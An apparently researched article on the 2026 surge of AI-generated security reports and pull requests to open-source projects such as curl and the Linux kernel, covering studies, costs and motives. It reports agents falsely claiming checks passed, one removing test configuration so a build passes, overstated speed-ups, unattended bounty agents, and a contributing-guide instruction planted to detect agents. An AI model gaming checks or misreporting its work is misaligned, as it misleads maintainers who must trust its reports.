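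By November, the lead developer of BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs in isolation, was saying that fixes there were arriving faster than new reports. Torvalds passed on the claim but thought most other areas had not reached that point, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). In the same week, the kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes announced that he would stop reviewing code outside the areas he maintains. AI-generated changes had gone from something he saw weekly to half of what he reviewed. Fixing bugs with AI may reduce the number of known flaws, but each fix gives reviewers more work.

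### How widespread is the increase?

When Stenberg asked other developers on the social network Mastodon in April, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python, Django and Wireshark, told him they had seen the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, and people with a problem to report were more likely to answer. Some projects have given figures, though. The team at OpenSSL, the encryption library used for much of the web's secure traffic, told Infosecurity Magazine in August that it had gone from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70.

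The broadest numbers come from GitHub, where private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May, according to the company's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). Part of that growth may come from projects that had only recently opened a private channel. GitHub found no clear fall in quality among requests for CVE numbers and continued to grant 91–94% of them. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of the quality of the original reports, because a project normally requests a number only after deciding that a flaw is real. GitHub's own reviewers also fell behind. From mid-April, some advisories took weeks to publish, so users could wait longer for a warning. Evans wrote in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (2026) that researchers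 were using private reporting "at record scale" in late November.

No single AI model can account for all this. The Register, a technology news site quoted by Slashdot, attributed the wave of fixes to Mythos, a bug-finding model that Anthropic launched in April. But reports to the kernel had been rising since January, and those to curl had improved by March. Mythos's first scan of curl also found only one low-severity problem, although people could have got better results later with it or similar models.

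### What Anthropic's scanner found in curl

Curl asked for one large batch of AI reports, and Stenberg published a full breakdown of the results. The batch came from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects for security flaws and sends the findings to their maintainers. In late October, curl maintainer Max Dymond applied for the project to join. On 5 November, curl received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one as medium severity and the rest as low, and listed another 23 findings as ordinary bugs.

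Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the team's verdicts on the 45:

| Curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of the scanner's 45 claims, 41 pointed to something that needed fixing. The one completely wrong report had the problem backwards. A maintainer who trusted the scanner's record and applied its patches without reading them would have added the vulnerability that report describes to curl.

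The scanner was much worse at deciding which faults were vulnerabilities. Only five of the 45 (11%) met curl's standard, and the team reduced the one medium rating to low. Among the other vulnerability reports curl received in 2026, the share of real vulnerabilities was higher, and about 43% turned out to be ordinary bugs. The comparison is slightly unfair to the scanner because curl had recently raised its standard for low severity, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

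The scanner drew the line between a bug and a vulnerability in the wrong place. It did label some findings as ordinary bugs, and unlike bounty hunters in 2025, it didn't call trivial problems critical. One likely reason for its mistakes is that a program can test whether a fault exists by running the code, but whether the fault endangers anyone depends on how other software uses curl, and much of that information isn't in curl's source code. Stenberg points out that human reporters get this wrong too.

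Reporting an ordinary bug as a vulnerability creates more work for maintainers. A project can fix an ordinary bug when someone has time, or leave it for a volunteer, but it has to assess a claimed vulnerability promptly. If the team accepts the claim, the vulnerability also needs an advisory and a CVE number that people around the world then have to act on. Stenberg also noted that the scanner's findings were mostly theoretical, since no user had ever run into them. By 18 November, the team had still not dealt with 11 of them. Many reports included a proposed patch. A few of these patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix.

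### Checking the findings before sending them

GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, tried doing more of that work themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot called Codename MDASH, in which the companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft security model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each problem was real and worked out a specific fix before anyone contacted the project. The manual checks averaged about two days per project.

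By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, found the checked reports much more efficient. The maintainer used to spend 30 minutes to an hour reading and understanding a security report before starting on a fix. At that rate, reading and understanding even 1,000 unfiltered findings would have taken maintainers 500 to 1,000 hours.

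The results are promising, but they come from the companies that ran the pilot, and Microsoft announced a new version of its security model at the same time. The figures also don't show how many of the remaining 44 reports the projects had rejected and how many were still waiting. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library that took part, said that fixing flaws was now the bottleneck, rather than finding them, because it depended on maintainers' limited time. Careful checking saves maintainers from reading bad reports, but somebody still has to review and release each fix.

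Inviting reports doesn't by itself guarantee a better selection. OSS-Scanner's reports were confirmed less often than curl's ordinary reports. The result was similar in June, when an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week searching curl for problems in cooperation with OpenAI. The search produced 22 issues, and a week later the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026. Stenberg is reconsidering whether curl should stay in OSS-Scanner if its findings remain so trivial.

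Stenberg also thinks that if curl hadn't asked for the scan, other people would have found the same flaws and reported them separately. One batch from Anthropic may therefore have replaced more reports, scattered and partly duplicate, though nobody has directly measured how many. A single known sender is also easier to manage. Stenberg could file the 45 findings over several days to spare his colleagues. When OSS-Scanner sent 25 more in the week before the December release, all rated low, the team put them off until after the release. That would have been harder with 25 separate researchers waiting for replies.

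## How many low-quality pull requests arrive, and how many come from unattended agents?

There is no reliable total for low-quality pull requests, and nobody has a sound estimate of how many come from unattended agents. Curl could publish a confirmed rate for its security reports because its team gives every report a verdict, but maintainers often close pull requests without explanation, and the code in a closed one may have been bad, late or unwanted. Researchers have therefore used indirect measures, such as maintainers' labels and the share of pull requests that projects merge. Together, these suggest that low-quality pull requests increased in 2025 and 2026, and that a few projects receive a great many of them.

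### Pull requests that maintainers marked as slop

The most direct count comes from *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026). When some maintainers reject a pull request, they add a term such as "slop" or "ai spam" to its title or labels. The researchers searched for these terms in 10,000 of the most popular and mature software projects on GitHub, covering pull requests up to the end of July 2026, and found 1,959 matches. One of them read the matches and removed 173 false ones, such as those where the label only meant that a bot had opened the pull request, which left 1,786.

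All of these pull requests came from 76 projects, and two projects accounted for 42% of them. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. Half of the 76 projects had four or fewer. Most of the 1,074 accounts that opened the pull requests opened only one, and the most active opened 52, so a few prolific spammers can't explain the total.

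The oldest of these pull requests dates from July 2024, and hardly any followed for about a year. There were 13 in September 2025, 50 in October, and 36 in November and December combined. The monthly number reached 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, and stayed at about that level in June and July.

Flagged pull requests were typically small, with medians of two changed files, 33 added lines and two deleted lines, although a few very large submissions raised the average to more than 1,400 added lines. The median number of changed files was also two in the earlier study that Raskin and colleagues used for comparison, which covered 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools existed. A maintainer therefore can't recognise most slop by its size. Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests linked to an issue in the project's tracker, so most were at least presented as answering an existing request.

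Only 14% of the flagged pull requests disclosed the use of AI when they were opened. In another 1.6%, the author admitted it after a maintainer asked. These figures don't show how often AI users in general disclose it, because maintainers may be less inclined to write "slop" on the work of someone who was open about it. Some of the flagged contributors may not have used AI. About 4% objected to the label or the closure, and some of them said they had written the code themselves.

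The researchers also read the comments to find out why maintainers had rejected the code. The largest group, 439 pull requests, had no explanation. The paper's abstract describes this as most of them, but 439 is about a quarter of the 1,779 that the researchers could still open. Transformers and Click accounted for 339 of the 439. These were the most common reasons that maintainers did give:

| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests |
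|---|---|
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| Pointless change | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| Author's profile looked suspicious | 82 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 |

Failures that anyone could check were less common. Maintainers said that 64 pull requests didn't fix the problem they were meant to, and 42 didn't build. One pull request to the monitoring tool Uptime Kuma got the build to pass by removing the configuration for the project's automated tests.

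The 1,786 are therefore pull requests that a maintainer regarded as AI slop, a looser category than bad code. Code that broke an AI policy or looked AI-generated could still have worked, and the researchers did not test it.

### Why counting labels is misleading

Raskin and colleagues treat their total as a lower bound. Their search could find a bad pull request only if a maintainer had marked it with one of a few words, and many maintainers presumably just close them. The other 9,924 projects may have received plenty of slop without their maintainers ever using the term. Some pull requests also disappear, as seven in the study did between the search and the reading. The researchers could check their matches for errors but had no way to tell how many pull requests they had missed.

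The monthly rise is harder to interpret than the total. If a project creates a "slop" label in May 2026, its count jumps from zero that month, even if it has been receiving similar pull requests for a year. Fourteen projects had their first flagged pull request in May 2026, more than in any other month. The phrase "AI slop" was also becoming popular among programmers over the same period, so some of the increase must reflect wider use of the term. But maintainers have little reason to create a label for something they rarely see, so the label's spread is weak evidence that the problem was growing.

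The researchers also did not count how many pull requests the 10,000 projects received in total, so the flagged share is unknown. The 294 large projects in a separate study, described below, received about 7,800 pull requests a week. By comparison, 335 flagged pull requests across 10,000 projects in all of July 2026 is a tiny number, so either slop is very rare or the labels catch only a small part of it.

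### What maintainers estimate

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many large open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about one in four incoming pull requests was "low quality or AI-generated", according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third. Maintainers of those large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and named burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work.

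The survey groups low-quality and AI-generated pull requests together, but they need to be counted separately. The one in four includes careful fixes by regular contributors who used AI, as well as terrible patches written by hand. Many programmers now use AI for ordinary work, so the AI-generated part could be large without being a problem. The figures are also based on maintainers' impressions, and maintainers are likely to remember bad pull requests better than routine ones. People who are annoyed about AI may also have been more likely to respond.

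Six in ten of the contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and tested it fully before submitting it, and very few admitted to sending it unchecked. About one in five said they never mention using AI. These answers may be consistent with the maintainers' complaints, because a small minority of careless people can produce a large share of the pull requests if AI lets each of them send many more.

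### Did projects receive more pull requests than expected?

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, collected 1.2 million pull requests that 294 popular projects received from 2023 to 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 and used it to predict what the 2025 figures would have been if the earlier pattern had continued. This method does not rely on anyone's judgement of quality.

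The projects received 6.8% more pull requests in 2025 than the model predicted, or about 520 extra a week. The share they merged was only about 1% lower than predicted. For one-time contributors, meaning people who had sent exactly one pull request or issue to a project, it was 18% lower, at about 41% instead of about 50%.

That fall fits the common complaint about strangers who use AI to send careless code and never return, but one-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week. Nearly all the rest came from people who had contributed to the same project more than once, and their merge rate was only 3.5% lower than predicted. Much of the extra volume was therefore probably ordinary work by regular contributors. At Kibana, a data-visualisation product made by the software company Elastic, pull requests rose from 364 a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, and a rise like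 that at a company project may have little to do with strangers.

Afroz and colleagues did not measure anyone's use of AI. They chose 2025 as the dividing line because maintainers' complaints became widespread then, so their method attributes to AI the effects of anything else that changed that year. They also removed accounts whose names marked them as bots, which excludes some coding agents, such as Devin. Their data stop in December 2025, before OpenClaw became popular and before most of the rise that Raskin and colleagues found. The study is good evidence that newcomers' pull requests were doing worse by 2025, but it doesn't show how many of those pull requests were slop, or how many there were in 2026.

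### Why coding agents have high acceptance rates

Results from studies of coding agents seem much more encouraging. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that people had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of a matching set of human pull requests. More than half of the merged agent pull requests needed no changes, almost the same proportion as for the merged human ones.

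The way the researchers built the sample explains much of this. They searched for a line that Claude Code adds to its pull requests, "Generated with Claude Code", and found 743 closed ones in projects with at least ten stars. They then looked for an equal number of human pull requests by the same author in the same project, and dropped 176 of the 743 because they couldn't find enough. A stranger sending a first contribution has no earlier pull requests to match, so this step probably removed many of the strangers. This is a sensible way to study what happens when a regular contributor starts using Claude Code, but we can learn little from it about a stranger's agent.

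Larger studies use AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. The 71% merge rate that Ehsani and colleagues reported comes from this collection. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, calculated the merged share of the closed pull requests for each agent. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, divided by all submitted pull requests, including those still open, and averaged the results over different types of task. Their rates are therefore lower:

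| Agent | Merged, of closed (Nakashima and colleagues) | Merged, of all submitted (Rahman and colleagues) | Account that opens the pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 85.8% | 83% | The operator's |
| Cursor | 74.6% | 67% | The operator's |
| Claude Code | 71.3% | 66% | The operator's |
| Devin | 55.5% | 55% | A bot's |
| GitHub Copilot | 55.0% | 45% | A bot's |
| Humans | 82.6% | – | – |

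Codex did slightly better than the humans. It also supplied almost two-thirds of the agents' pull requests, so any overall rate from this collection mostly reflects Codex.

The last column of the table comes from *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software run faster. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the person running them, who often has the right to merge them. Of the merged performance fixes, the operator merged 81% of those from Codex, 84% from Claude Code and 95% from Cursor. Copilot and Devin have their own bot accounts, so somebody else has to approve their work. The three agents whose operators can approve their own pull requests also have the highest acceptance rates.

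Owners can merge their own agents' changes within minutes, and an acceptance rate counts those merges as successes even if the code doesn't work. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying sound waves, had Codex write a change meant to store a spectrogram's data so that zooming didn't recalculate it, and merged it four minutes later. Qi and colleagues found that the new code checked a stored value that it never set, so the program recalculated everything as before.

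*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) examined who started the agents behind pull requests in 316 projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Project owners or members launched 43.8% of the pull requests, and collaborators and earlier contributors launched another 32.1%. Only 3.7% came from people Russo could identify as outsiders. He could not attribute the remaining fifth, nearly all of which came from Devin. Even if outsiders launched all of those, they would account for less than a quarter of the total.

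Russo's sample also favours projects that have adopted agents, because each project needed at least ten pull requests from agents and ten from humans. A project that receives one bad agent pull request a month from a stranger may not have qualified. But Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, found a similar pattern in a larger group of projects and in data up to September 2026. Farrag counted review comments on agents' pull requests, and an owner, member or collaborator had opened the pull request in 43% of cases for Claude Code, 38% for Codex and 51% for Cursor. Those figures leave out pull requests that nobody else commented on, including any that people merged from their own agents.

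Most of the agents in these studies were therefore working for people the maintainers already knew. The high acceptance rates are compatible with the complaints about slop because the two concern different senders.

An acceptance rate for strangers' agents would be more useful, but the closest figure from Qi and colleagues may include work that maintainers requested. Projects merged only 3 of 48 fixes, or 6%, from accounts that GitHub recorded as having no association with the project. Most of those accounts were the Copilot and Devin bots, and GitHub lists a bot as having no association until the project merges one of its pull requests, even if a maintainer asked the bot to do the work. The 6% therefore mostly describes projects that had never accepted anything from that agent. Qi and colleagues also found that the project's habits made a large difference. Projects that had merged at most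 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the new fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% accepted 84%.

### Does a merge show that the code works?

Acceptance rates would be a poor measure of quality even with a better sample. Rahman and colleagues found that 90.6% of the agents' pull requests had no review comments, and Russo found that more than half of the merged ones were merged within six minutes. Someone may have read the code carefully before then, for example while the agent was writing it, but the public record doesn't show it.

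Rejection is just as hard to interpret. Nakashima and colleagues read 654 rejected pull requests and found no explanation in 68% of them. The figure for human work was 62%, so the lack of explanation isn't specific to AI. Some of the rejected pull requests were never meant to succeed, including one that its author described as "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this."

Qi and colleagues also ran some of the code. They chose 30 rejected pull requests in which agents had tried to make software faster and reported a measured improvement, and got 23 to run. For each of the 23, they ran the same task three times on the old code and three times on the new. They counted a claim as reproduced if the improvement they measured was at least half of what the pull request had stated.

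Only 6 of the 23 claimed speed-ups held up. Another four fixes were faster than the old code, but by less than half the claimed amount, and the other 13 claims failed completely. Six of those 13 fixes made the software slower. One agent claimed its new method of removing duplicate file paths was two to seven times faster, but with 1,000 paths it took two and a half times as long as the old code. The median speed-up across all 23 fixes was 2%.

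A maintainer who accepted these claims because they came with numbers would usually have been wrong. But the sample is small and includes only fixes that projects had already rejected, so it can't show how often agents' claims are false in general. In 16 of the 23 cases, the researchers' AI agent created the test task because the pull request didn't supply a usable one, and a different task might have given a better result. The pull requests also date from October 2025 or earlier, so they came from older agents.

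The researchers also tested 30 merged fixes, with more runs and a stricter standard. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the software did on inputs that the project's tests didn't cover. The two groups can't be compared directly because the researchers chose and tested them differently. Still, a merge doesn't guarantee that a fix does what its description claims, so the share of pull requests that are merged isn't a reliable measure of the share that are good.

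### The contributing-guide test

None of this shows how many pull requests come from unattended agents. Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) describes the closest thing to direct evidence, an experiment by a maintainer who uses the name punkpeye. Punkpeye runs awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of programs that connect AI models to outside tools and data. Developers send pull requests to add their own programs to it. Early in 2026, pull requests rose from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more, and their descriptions started to sound mechanical.

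After someone on a chat server jokingly suggested it, Punkpeye added a note for automated agents to the project's contributing guide, which explains how to submit changes. The note said that agents could get their pull requests merged faster by adding three robot emoji to the end of the title. In the next 24 hours, 21 of 40 new pull requests had the emoji. Punkpeye thought another eight came from bots that had not followed the instruction, which would bring the total to 29, or just over 70%.

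The 21 pull requests are much better evidence of agent use than a maintainer's feeling that some text looks AI-generated. In nearly all of them, an agent had probably read the guide and written the title, and nobody had removed the emoji before submission. But a developer might have asked a coding agent to submit a program to the list, checked the result and left the emoji in because the guide promised a faster merge. A person writing by hand could even have added them for the same reason. The test mostly detects whether an agent prepared the pull request, not whether a person approved it.

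The test also misses agents that never open the guide. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, the maintainers of AutoGPT, an open-source project for building agents, found that better guidelines and documentation didn't improve AI-written contributions, because coding tools don't read such documents unless told to. The list could therefore have received well over 21 agent-written pull requests, as punkpeye suspected.

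The result can't be applied to open source as a whole, because the list attracts people who build tools for AI agents and want publicity for them, and adding an entry to a list is easy to automate. Forty pull requests is also a small number. Even if they had been a random sample of those sent to this list, the true share with the emoji could plausibly have been anywhere from about 37% to 67%.

Punkpeye's other observations suggest that some agents could carry out long tasks. Some answered comments and responded to review feedback. The list requires each program to pass checks on Glama's website, and at least one bot signed up there and configured the software needed to run the checks. Others falsely claimed that their checks were passing. A person could have been supervising any of these agents, though it seems unlikely that many people would knowingly approve a false claim the maintainer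 could easily check.

### Why there is no sound estimate

The large collections of agents' pull requests can't fill this gap, because they identify agents by the traces that well-known coding tools leave behind. Farrag looked for known bot accounts, branch names that begin with a tool's name, and standard phrases in the description. An OpenClaw agent that uses an ordinary GitHub account may leave none of these traces, in which case researchers would count its pull requests as human or leave them out. Farrag and Russo both acknowledge that their "human" groups consist of pull requests in which they found no sign of an agent.

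Even a tool's signature doesn't show how closely a person supervised it, though account behaviour offers some clues. The Transformers project automatically flags new accounts and accounts that have copied an unusually large number of projects within 24 hours. Raskin and colleagues also found new accounts that had opened several pull requests in a short time. Either an unattended agent or a student using a coding tool could easily behave this way.

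GitHub can see more than outside researchers can, such as whether a pull request came through its website or from a program. That still wouldn't show whether the agent was unattended, because an operator who approves every action can have a program send the request. A sound estimate would need a broad sample of projects, a way to recognise agents even when they don't read a particular file, and answers from operators about what they had checked. Nobody has published such a study. The only direct test so far covers one list on one day, and it can't separate unattended agents from supervised ones.

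## Why do people send agents to projects, and who bears the cost?

Some operators have written about why they sent an agent to open-source projects. In other cases, the only evidence of a motive is a maintainer's guess. Most of the motives, such as money and reputation, predate AI agents. AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to act on them, but the project still has to review whatever arrives.

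### What senders want

Money is the easiest motive to document. Some projects pay a bounty to whoever completes a particular task, such as adding a feature. In *I Let an AI Agent Hunt Open Source Bounties for 96 Hours*, zk0x (2026) describes giving an agent full access to a GitHub account and telling it to find such tasks and submit code, with no approval step. Over four days in May and June, the agent opened about 240 pull requests. Projects merged 72 and rejected 90. zk0x put the earnings at $500–800, partly in one project's own tokens, and the running costs at about $30. The account is self-published, and its totals don't quite add up.

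The instructions can be much vaguer than that. *I'm an AI Agent Who Submitted 4 Bounty PRs in One Night*, a blog post by sami openlife, is written in the voice of an OpenClaw agent whose operator gave it GitHub access and told it to "go make money". A person could have written the post, but the setup it describes is easy to arrange.

Archestra, a start-up with an open-source AI platform, offered $900 for a new feature, and the issue grew to 253 comments. According to *Let's talk about AI slop* (Iskhakov, 2026), AI accounts filled it with pointless implementation plans and sometimes attacked the maintainers. Another request drew 27 pull requests, most of which the senders had not tried to test. One team member had to spend half a day every week clearing up.

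Joshua Rogers, who finds bugs with AI and checks them himself, argues in Elektroniktidningen's *cURL removes bug bounties* that the real reward for finding a flaw in curl is fame rather than money. He adds that a bounty worth a lunch in Sweden can be a large sum in a poorer country.

Reputation also matters to job seekers, because GitHub profiles show how often someone contributes, and recruiters look at them. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes three pull requests from an account that had been almost inactive since late 2018. Claude had corrected spelling and grammar in the code's comments. The corrections were right, but Neil decided they had nothing to do with the project and closed all three without replying. He was guessing that the contributor wanted to improve a CV, and a nervous beginner might also start by fixing typos.

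Companies that sell scanners can advertise them by finding bugs in a well-known project. In August 2026, Stenberg posted that two AI tools, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security, no longer found anything to report in curl. AISLE, a security company, then ran its own scanner and sent 29 reports. Within days, curl's team gave six of them CVE numbers, all at low severity. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) presents this as a six–nil win over the larger companies and ends by offering readers a code audit. Curl's users got six fixes, and AISLE got an independent judgment of its product from curl's maintainers, a point Fort stressed.

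Other operators are curious. zk0x also wanted to know whether agents could contribute anything useful, and the operator in the matplotlib case later called the agent a "social experiment". Such experiments don't have to create work for anyone else. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) describes a copy of the library he found in which someone had apparently told an agent to fix every open issue. The fixes weren't worth merging, but the person never submitted them, so he had nothing to review.

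Many senders want to help. In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026), who sits on the steering council of Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, thinks most do, even though they are "drowning the maintainers". De Icaza meant well when he offered the game engine Godot a small fix that his team had written with AI and already used in production.

### The effort that used to limit contributions

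When projects took patches by mailing list, an outsider had to join the list, learn the project's habits, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes this effort as a filter. It meant that most contributions came from people who had engaged with the project, though it didn't guarantee good code. It also kept out people who might have contributed something useful, and many projects therefore worked to lower the barrier. Pull requests and issues for beginners made contributing easier long before AI did.

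The effort of writing a patch used to limit how many a project received. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, call this limit "natural effort-based backpressure" in a policy quoted in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). In engineering, backpressure is whatever makes a sender slow down when the receiver can't keep up. Few people would spend a weekend on a patch that the project would probably ignore, but an agent can write one in minutes.

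zk0x's figures show how small the sender's share has become. The developer spent about four hours on the whole experiment, which is one minute for each pull request, plus about 13 cents in running costs. If maintainers spent only ten minutes on each, they spent 40 hours between them. Most projects got little in return. Outside the four that accepted the most, maintainers merged only 8 of 155.

Bounty funds had also put most of their money into finding flaws, which made more sense when that was the slowest part of the work. The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for curl's rewards, spent 80% on new findings and 20% on fixing them, according to HackerOne.

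### Working out the cost of one scan

Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* compares the cost of running an AI scan with the cost of checking its findings. The company, which sells application security software, had an AI model scan a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Contrast Security assumed that a security engineer would need 30 minutes to read each finding, trace the code and decide whether the problem was real. That comes to 1,780 hours, nearly a year of full-time work. At $72 an hour, checking all the findings would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

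The result depends heavily on the 30 minutes, which is an assumption. Here is the same calculation with other times:

| Triage time per finding | Total hours | Cost at $72 an hour | Compared with the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 297 | $21,360 | 68 times |
| 30 minutes | 1,780 | $128,160 | 407 times |
| 2 hours | 7,120 | $512,640 | 1,627 times |

Five minutes might be enough for an obvious mistake, such as one finding that the scanner rated critical even though the database query already had the standard protection against the attack. Two hours is closer to what curl's maintainers spend, since Stenberg put the work at "hours to days per issue" in his October slides. For triage to cost no more than the scan, the engineer would have to judge each finding in under five seconds.

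These figures come from Contrast Security, a vendor whose own approach is to monitor running applications, so it has a reason to make AI scanning look expensive. It also admits that many of the findings don't deserve triage. The company was checking its own application, and a volunteer project would probably never receive all 3,560 findings from one sender. The example is much more useful as a guide to how cheaply one person can create work than as an estimate of what any project has paid.

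A second test by the same company is more useful for open source because it shows what happens when the sender spends more. Contrast Security ran three scanners on an application with 50,000 lines. The simple one cost $3 and returned 36 findings, which would cost $1,296 to triage at 30 minutes each. A set of specialised agents cost $50 and returned 8 findings, which would cost $288 to triage. An Anthropic security product cost $236 and returned 19, which would cost $684. Triage would therefore cost 432 times as much as the simple scan, but only about six times as much as the $50 scan and three times as much as the $236 one. Only the two more expensive scans found the two clearest real flaws.

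Contrast Security concludes that better scanning mostly moves the cost from one step to another, which is fair for a company that pays for both. In open source, the sender pays for the scan and the maintainers do the work that follows. A sender who chose the $50 scan over the $3 one would spend $47 more and save the maintainers about $1,000 worth of work. The sender gets none of that saving, so the $3 scan is tempting.

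### Is maintainers' attention a commons?

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) describes this as a tragedy of the commons. The idea comes from a 1968 essay by the ecologist Garrett Hardin about a pasture that anyone may use. Each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra cow, while everyone shares the damage to the grass, so the herders keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture. In software, the shared resource is the time and expertise of the people who review contributions. Each sender gets the full benefit of one more pull request, while everyone who depends on those reviewers loses a little. Baltes and colleagues think better AI won't remove the problem by itself, because total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a person has to check some part of each one.

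In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. They found the discussions by searching for the phrase "AI slop" in September 2025, so the posts over-represent people who were already annoyed. The posts are good evidence of what reviewers resent, such as having to do the sender's checking, but not of how many projects have the problem.

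Archestra's experience fits the theory well. The flood of comments buried the conversations of people seriously working on the bounty, so it hurt other contributors as well as the maintainers. In one respect, open source may be worse off than Hardin's pasture, because his herders had to live with the ruined grass, while an agent's operator can move to another project. zk0x recommends moving on after a project has closed three of your pull requests.

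The comparison is weaker on access, because a project can shut people out, while Hardin's pasture was open to all. The database project SQLite takes bug reports but no outside code, and the web browser project Ladybird accepts code changes only from its maintainers. Baltes and colleagues account for this in their remedy, which draws on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom. She studied communities that kept shared resources in good condition by making and enforcing their own rules. Baltes and colleagues propose that every contributor, whether or not they used AI, should have to show how they checked their work.

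Maintainers' attention is therefore a commons only as long as they choose to keep their project open to outside contributions. The commons argument fits security reports better than pull requests, because maintainers can refuse unsolicited code but can't safely ignore a report of a real flaw.

Turning away contributors who use AI can also hurt a project's users. Godot rejected de Icaza's fix under its AI rules because he disclosed that he had used AI to write it. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements, and he says that teams like his keep them in their own copies of the code. AI has made those copies easy to maintain, so the rejections mainly hurt Godot's other users, who don't get the improvements. He sympathises with Godot's wish to protect its volunteers, but points out that someone who hid their use of AI might have got the same fix accepted.

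Archestra built a bot to close bad pull requests, but it also closed a few legitimate ones. Treude and Baltes say that restrictions may reduce the knowledge sharing that happens in code review and give newcomers fewer chances to show a project's owners that they can be trusted.

### What projects gain

Some maintainers welcome what AI has brought them. Curl's record number of contributors in 2026 includes many more first-time authors than in any earlier year. Stenberg thought AI was clearly part of the reason, because it gave people the help and confidence they needed. A restrictive policy might have turned these newcomers away.

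De Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests SwiftTerm receives involve AI. The early fixes were often wrong, but over the past year most have come close to the right solution. He used to get bug reports that he might fix if he had a free evening. Now the person who found the bug often sends a patch, which he values even when it needs work because it shows that a real user had the problem. A patch from an agent used to collect bounties is weaker evidence of this, since its operator may never have used the software.

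Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT is even more welcoming. He described agents' pull requests to GitHub as "somebody else paying for your compute". AutoGPT added instructions that coding agents load automatically, and it made tests compulsory. It now almost never receives pull requests that don't work, though many don't fit its plans. AutoGPT's developers build agents for a living, so they are unusually well placed to manage agents sent by other people.

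Senders can also do more of the work themselves. AISLE suggested fixes along with its reports to OpenSSL, and the project used those fixes directly for 5 of 12 vulnerabilities.

AI can also reduce the work of reviewing. De Icaza has Claude and ChatGPT review a patch before he reads it line by line. They regularly find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. Curl uses AI review bots too, though a person still approves every change.

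AI seems less reliable at sorting security findings. In a Contrast Security test, Claude judged 523 findings it had produced, confirming 1.1% and marking 73% as needing more analysis. A panel of three models from different companies confirmed 14.9%, but engineers found that half of the findings that passed were false. These models were older than the ones de Icaza uses, and newer ones may do better.

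The maintainers usually have to pay for these tools. De Icaza is happy to pay, partly because not every contributor can afford the best models. AutoGPT has a test system that sends eight agents to examine a pull request, but it is so expensive that the team now runs it only on very small or very large ones. Many projects have far less to spend. The Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, took in about $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's income (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*).

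## What happened at matplotlib, and did the agent act on its own?

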